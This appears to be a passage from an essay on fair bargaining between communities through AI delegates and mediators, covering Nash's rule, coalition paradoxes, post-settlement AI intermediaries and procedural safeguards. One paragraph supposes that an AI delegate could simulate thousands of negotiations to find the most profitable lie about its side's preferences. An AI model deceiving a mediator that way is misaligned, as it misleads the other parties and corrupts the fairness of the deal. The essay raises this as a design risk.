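Lying about outside options is more harmful, and a corrective weight makes it more tempting for A. With equal weights, each point that A adds to the claimed value of its alternative brings it half a point. If the mediator lowers A's weight to 1/6 to protect B, each added point brings A five sixths of a point, because A is credited with the whole point and its share of the surplus falls by only a sixth of a point. The same lie brings B only one sixth of a point. An equal starting point with the safeguard avoids most of this problem, since A gains nothing by exaggerating unless it claims an alternative worth more than 50 points, and the mediator would need to check only claims above that level.

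Parties can also lie about which issues matter to them. In the earlier example, a school's dress code is worth 80 points to A and 20 to B, and its timetable is worth 20 to A and 80 to B. If neither community has an outside option and both are honest, Nash's rule gives each 80 points.

Now A falsely reports values of 40 for the dress code and 60 for the timetable. Nash's rule still gives A the dress code, but adds a one-in-six chance of getting its way on the timetable. Measured by their true values, A's result rises to about 83 points and B's falls to about 67. If B also tells the mirror-image lie, the mediator concludes that A cares more about the timetable and B about the dress code. It then gives each community the issue it cares less about, and each ends up with 20 points.

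Kıbrıs notes that when the order of a party's preferences is private, as it is here, no single lie is always best. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the same danger of lying when several groups' stated preferences shape one AI model. An AI mediator could compare a community's statement with its past decisions, but a delegate that can run thousands of simulated negotiations could search for the lie that gets its side the best deal.

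### When joining forces lowers a group's share

Even honest parties can do badly if the rule counts delegates instead of people. Suppose three communities of equal size, A, B and C, must all agree on how to divide the 100 points, and none has an alternative. With one delegate each, Nash's rule gives each community about 33 points. If B and C combine and send a single delegate, the rule gives 50 points to A and 50 to the coalition. B and C now have 25 points each, although people usually form coalitions to become stronger.

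Harsanyi pointed out this effect, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. One explanation is that B and C have exchanged two rights to speak for one. *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions* analyses a model in which members of a coalition keep their own chances to make proposals, and the paradox disappears in the example it studies. Weighting each side by the number of communities in it, as in Kalai's interpretation, also removes the paradox here. A coalition of two communities then has a weight of 2/3 and gets about 67 points, the same as B and C would get if they bargained separately.

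The paradox is a problem for Krier's proposal that the delegates of 10,000 residents should form a coalition and name one price to a polluting factory. Nash's rule would give the coalition half the surplus. If each resident bargained separately and could block the deal, the residents would together get nearly all of it. But 10,000 separate vetoes would probably prevent any deal, so the residents may still be better off with half.

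People don't always bargain as this theory predicts. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could negotiate with a third separately or together. In theory only one of the two had an interest in joining forces, but many pairs still negotiated together. This had no significant effect on their own payoffs, while the third player earned less. A weak community might therefore lose little by joining a coalition, but it has no reason to expect a gain based on this experiment.

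The designer of a negotiating system still has to decide what counts as a party. If each delegate has equal weight, a community can increase its share by splitting into several groups, each with its own delegate, which is easy when the delegates are AI agents. If weight depends on membership, a community gains nothing by splitting but has a reason to inflate its membership list, so someone has to check the lists.

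## An AI intermediary that improves a deal after it is struck

An AI intermediary can leave the parties' deal in place and look only for changes that both would accept. It then doesn't have to decide how much each party deserves, as a mediator that applies weights does. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tested such an intermediary with 344 people in the United States in January 2026 and was published that December.

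Participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. One played a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They chatted by text, and either could make a binding offer with a price and any other terms. In the control group, their agreement was final. In the other group, an AI intermediary running on GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately for three minutes each. It had access to their agreement and chat but not their role instructions, so it learned their private circumstances only if they chose to share them. It used both interviews to write a revised deal, which replaced the first one only if both people accepted it.

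Both people accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 per cent. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did. The revised price was the same as the original in 73 pairs and lower in the other two. Nearly all the changes were to non-price terms, which appeared in only 12 of the 75 original agreements but in every revised one. Most revised deals set out when and how the buyer would pay, and who would handle the transfer and its fees.

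On a 7-point scale, people who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They also rated the agreement as fairer to both sides, at 5.55 compared with 4.84.

Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the AI usually found a deal that was better for at least one side and worse for neither. That is plausible, but they did not score the deals. Participants knew that their bonus depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, and they had read that the AI would look for "win-win improvements". This gave them some reason to accept a longer contract whatever it contained. The control group was not interviewed, so the attention that other participants received in their interviews may also explain part of the difference in satisfaction.

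### Why people reveal more once the price is fixed

Howard Raiffa of Harvard Business School came up with the idea of reopening a finished deal, which he called a post-settlement settlement. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes a simple form in which the parties pause before carrying out their agreement and ask each other whether they could improve it. Yang and Nyarko tested a version in which a neutral third party speaks to each side in confidence.

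Suppose the buyer needs the domain quickly for a product launch. While they are negotiating the price, she hides this, because a seller who knew could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can ask for a fast transfer, and a seller who also wants to finish quickly can admit it.

Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang that supports this reasoning. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would like most, and in some cases that location was also the cheapest for them. If they recommended it before the auction, competition could push the price down. Only 42 per cent of bidders recommended the location beforehand, but 94 per cent of winners recommended it afterwards.

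Even after the price is fixed, the parties still have some reasons for secrecy. A seller who knows the buyer's deadline could demand something in return for a fast transfer. The intermediary limits this by making a single proposal that neither side can counter. Two communities that share an assistant will also negotiate again, so what one reveals this year could weaken its position next year. They would need more confidence that the intermediary will keep their information secret than two strangers trading a domain would.

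Older software for post-settlement talks had much less success. In a 1997 study, 14 pairs reached this stage with an inefficient deal; six reopened the deal and three improved it. In a larger study from 2016, 21 of 163 pairs improved their deal. The programs relied on preferences that people had entered before the talks, although these often changed. People also had to resume haggling to improve the deal. GPT-4.1 asked about current preferences and wrote the new deal itself. But the older studies counted improvements in scored payoffs, while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

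### The first deal becomes the new disagreement point

If either side rejects the revised deal, the original one stands. The original deal therefore becomes the new disagreement point, so any advantage that one party won in the first round carries over.

Suppose community A has 70 points from the original agreement and B has 30, and an intermediary finds extra terms worth 20 points in total. Nash's rule divides the new gain equally, so A ends up with 80 and B with 40, and A keeps its 40-point lead.

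Starting from the communities' real alternatives would have given the same result here, because 70–30 is already what Nash's rule recommends when A's own assistant is worth 40. But if a weak delegate had settled for only 25 points for B, the revised deal would give A 85 and B 35, so B would still lose out because of its delegate's mistake. The second stage treats the first deal as a legitimate starting point even when anchoring, a poor agent or a better argument shaped it.

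The intermediary could give B more of the new gain. If B got all 20 points, the result would be 70–50, and A would have no reason to refuse or accept. To make the communities equal without taking anything from A, the intermediary would have to find at least 40 points of new value and give all of it to B.

In the domain sale, people rated the agreement as fairer even though the price rarely changed. A seller who had accepted too little still got the same price, but with clearer payment terms. Fairness ratings can therefore rise while the original imbalance remains.

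Expecting a second stage could also change how people negotiate the first. A might push harder because it will keep whatever it wins, or B might settle too early, hoping the intermediary will help later.

### Procedures that act before the first deal

Other procedures try to prevent an advantage from entering the deal in the first place. Each targets a different source of power:

| Procedure | Advantage it targets | What can still favour one party |
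|---|---|---|
| Same model for every party | A better agent | Better instructions, more attention, a role the model favours |
| Simultaneous sealed proposals | The first offer | Skill in choosing what to propose |
| A mediator's single draft | The first offer and skill in haggling | The mediator's own leanings, better submissions |
| Equal-length or structured statements | Length and formatting | Better choice of content |
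| Numbers-only offers | Argument | Anchoring, skill in choosing numbers |

None of them changes what the parties can get by leaving.

Giving every party the same model removes the kind of gap that hurt people who had Haiku in *Project Deal*, but it does not guarantee an even split. Liang and Xu found that some models favour buyers and others favour sellers when they play both roles. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) found that using the same model on both sides made results neither fairer nor less fair on average, across more than 80,000 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 models from 2024 and 2025.

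It may also matter which party's agent is upgraded. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports on 1,049 games in which one agent held money and another asked for some of it. The holder's model explained about half of the variation in how much the holder gave, and the requester's model explained about 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent. If the same is true of negotiations over values, a community asking for a change to an existing rule may gain little from a better agent. But the prompt told holders to keep the money, so the experiment may partly have measured how strictly each model follows instructions.

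Parties that use the same model can still differ in how much attention they give it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found that agents earned 13.7 per cent more on average when a user took part in the negotiation. The gain was 7 per cent when the user was consulted at the start, and there was no gain when the user was present but contributed nothing. A community with paid staff could answer its delegate's questions throughout the talks, while one that relies on volunteers might not. Requiring a proper consultation at the start would give parties with little time about half of the benefit.

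A system's designer could also help weaker agents without giving everyone the same agent. *PieArena* (Zhu et al.) found that extra planning tools greatly improved mid- and lower-tier models but helped frontier models much less.

#### Sealed proposals

Sealed proposals prevent anyone from anchoring on another party's opening offer. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) uses them in a market with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent names a price without seeing the others' prices. The program then matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on, as long as the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices.

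There is evidence that AI agents react to the first number when proposals aren't sealed. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), opening offers varied widely on the side that moved first, while the other side's clustered around the first offer. People may need sealed proposals more than AI agents do. In *GLEE*, the correlation between the first offer and the proposer's final payoff was 0.63 when an AI made the offer to a person, and 0.18 when a person made it to an AI. Sealing the proposals would also stop the agents that Bansal and colleagues studied from accepting whichever proposal arrives first.

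But sealed proposals can prevent good deals, because each side has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the buyer's value *v* for an item and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. In a well-known equilibrium of this game, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 8.33 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 25. They trade only if the item is worth at least 25 dollars more to the buyer than to the seller. If the buyer values it at 70 dollars and the seller's cost is 50, the buyer bids 55 and the seller asks 58.33, so they lose a deal worth 20 dollars to them together.

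A better rule could not prevent all such losses. Bergemann and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that no rule can secure every worthwhile trade when values are private, taking part is voluntary, nobody subsidises the deal and honesty is in each side's interest. Further rounds could save some deals, but the parties would then see each other's earlier numbers.

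Two communities can submit sealed numbers for their shares of influence, but two draft rules on religious dress have no midpoint. A mediator would have to combine the rules, and its own judgement would affect the result.

#### A single draft by a mediator

When a mediator writes the only draft, neither party can anchor the other with an opening offer, and a delegate's skill at haggling matters less. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) gives some evidence that an AI can find trade-offs, although its mediator made suggestions during the talks instead of writing a single draft. In the experiment, 164 people played a seller in an angry dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Some had no mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had GPT-5. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities.

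GPT-5 suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, and human mediators did so at 7 per cent of theirs. GPT-5 also reduced the sellers' negative emotions. Where the two sides' priorities differed most, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to gain more in total than pairs with a human one, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Disputes ended without a deal in 47 per cent of cases with GPT-5, 54 per cent with no mediator and 58 per cent with a human, differences that could easily be due to chance. Hale and Gratch did not give either side more power, so a good trade-off in their experiment is weak evidence about whether an AI would favour the stronger party.

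The fairness standard a mediator applies can also depend on how its task is worded. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that a language model's standard mostly depended on what it was asked to decide, not on the division it was judging. An operator could therefore affect the draft by rewording the task, without telling the mediator to favour anyone. The parties should see the mediator's instructions before they agree to use it.

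#### Equal statements or no words at all

A mediator could require statements of equal length or have every community fill in the same form. This would reduce the advantage of longer or better-formatted submissions, which swayed several of the AI judges described earlier. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on a value compromise, and a form would be biased against a community if it had no place for what that community cares about. Interviews like those in the domain sale would let the mediator ask everyone the same questions and still hear answers that a form would have no place for.

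Restricting negotiators to numerical offers removes argument. *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) reports the human house-sale experiment that Shah and colleagues compared their models with. Pairs who could exchange only numbers agreed on almost the same average price as pairs who talked. But their prices varied more, with a standard deviation of 10,400 dollars compared with 3,100 for pairs who talked, and fewer of them reached a deal (90 per cent compared with 97 per cent).

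Being unable to talk thus gave neither buyers nor sellers an advantage on average, but it made individual deals less even. If every price had stayed within the 10,000-dollar zone of possible agreement, the standard deviation could not have been much above 5,000 dollars. Some people who couldn't talk must therefore have agreed to a price that lost them money, unless they mistyped it.

*GLEE* reports similar results for AI agents. In its bargaining games, allowing messages brought the split slightly closer to even and raised the total gain. But in games where a seller tried to persuade a buyer of a product's quality, messages made the results less fair. Liang and Xu found that removing words helped buyers with some companies' models and sellers with others, so a numbers-only rule can create a new imbalance. Such a rule would also prevent communities from explaining their reasons.

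### Choosing which agents may negotiate

A platform can also intervene before the talks begin, when the parties choose their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, the 2026 version of their position paper, treat this choice as a game in itself. In one invented example, each of two parties chooses a strong, costly model or a cheap one. Party 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which strengthens its bargaining position. Left alone, both choose the cheap model and Party 2 adds the tool. These are the payoffs under different rules:

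| Rule | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| No tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| No tool, and both must use the strong model | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Banning the tool produces the largest total, but Party 2 loses 0.05 and would vote against it. Party 1 gains 0.72, so it could pay Party 2 any amount between 0.05 and 0.72 and both would benefit. Without payments, they could agree to the last rule, which leaves both better off than no restriction. The total is smaller than under a ban, and nearly all of the gain goes to Party 2, which owns the tool.

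Madmon and Tennenholtz used the bargaining results from *GLEE* to test such rules on real models. Limiting both parties to most of Google's Gemini models raised their total payoff by about 11 per cent. Vouchers that each party received only if both used the recommended models raised it by about 30 per cent, at a cost of about 10 per cent of the original total. These percentages look large because the starting total was only 0.073, as *GLEE* reports payoffs relative to the average result. Including one outdated Gemini model in the permitted list could have left the parties worse off than having no rule.

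Their main measure is the parties' combined payoff, which can rise while one party falls further behind. They acknowledge that a dominant party may lose from mediation and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off. Like the post-settlement procedure, that requirement would protect whatever advantage the dominant party already had.

The parties can also disagree about the format of the negotiation. In another of their examples, a party with a powerful model wants the agents to negotiate in free language, while a party with a limited one wants structured messages. Each format is worth 5 to the party that prefers it and 3 to the other, and both lose 2 if their formats don't match. A mediator that tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both gives each an average of 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. With unequal communities, the coin toss would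 at least stop the stronger one from always choosing the format.

### What a strong party would accept, and what a rule could require

A strong party can easily accept a post-settlement settlement, because it can veto any change. Under the other procedures, it gives something up, but the loss may be small. By the rough estimate from camera prices, a bolder opening demand would bring A only 2 to 5 points. A might give that up for a faster agreement, or for one that B is less likely to challenge later. It might also accept sealed proposals if it expects to be the slower party in a future negotiation.

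A platform that both communities need can go further and require them to follow the procedure if they want to use the platform. Community A would have reason to stay as long as the procedure left it with more than its own assistant is worth to it.

Such a platform could offer every party the same choice of models, keep proposals sealed until all have arrived and publish tests of whether its models favour particular roles. It could also offer a confidential review after each deal. These measures are easier to check than the fairness of the final compromise. However, Madmon and Tennenholtz warn that banning useful tools can hold back innovation or lead people to evade the ban.

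A law could require the intermediary to keep each side's information secret and never use it against that side. Yang and Nyarko call an intermediary with such duties an information fiduciary. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company can't be loyal to its users when it also owes loyalty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replies that the law already governs many people who have duties to several parties. Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker when the intermediary serves two people in a single transaction and does not make money from their information. The objection would be stronger if A owned the intermediary or paid for it, so a law could also require independent funding.

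A law that covered every platform would stop A from escaping these rules by moving the talks elsewhere, but A could still stop negotiating and run its own assistant. To reduce that advantage, a law would have to change what happens without an agreement. For example, it could require A to give B limited access to its assistant while the talks are stalled. If that access were worth 20 points to B without making A worse off, A would get 60 points under Nash's rule instead of 70.
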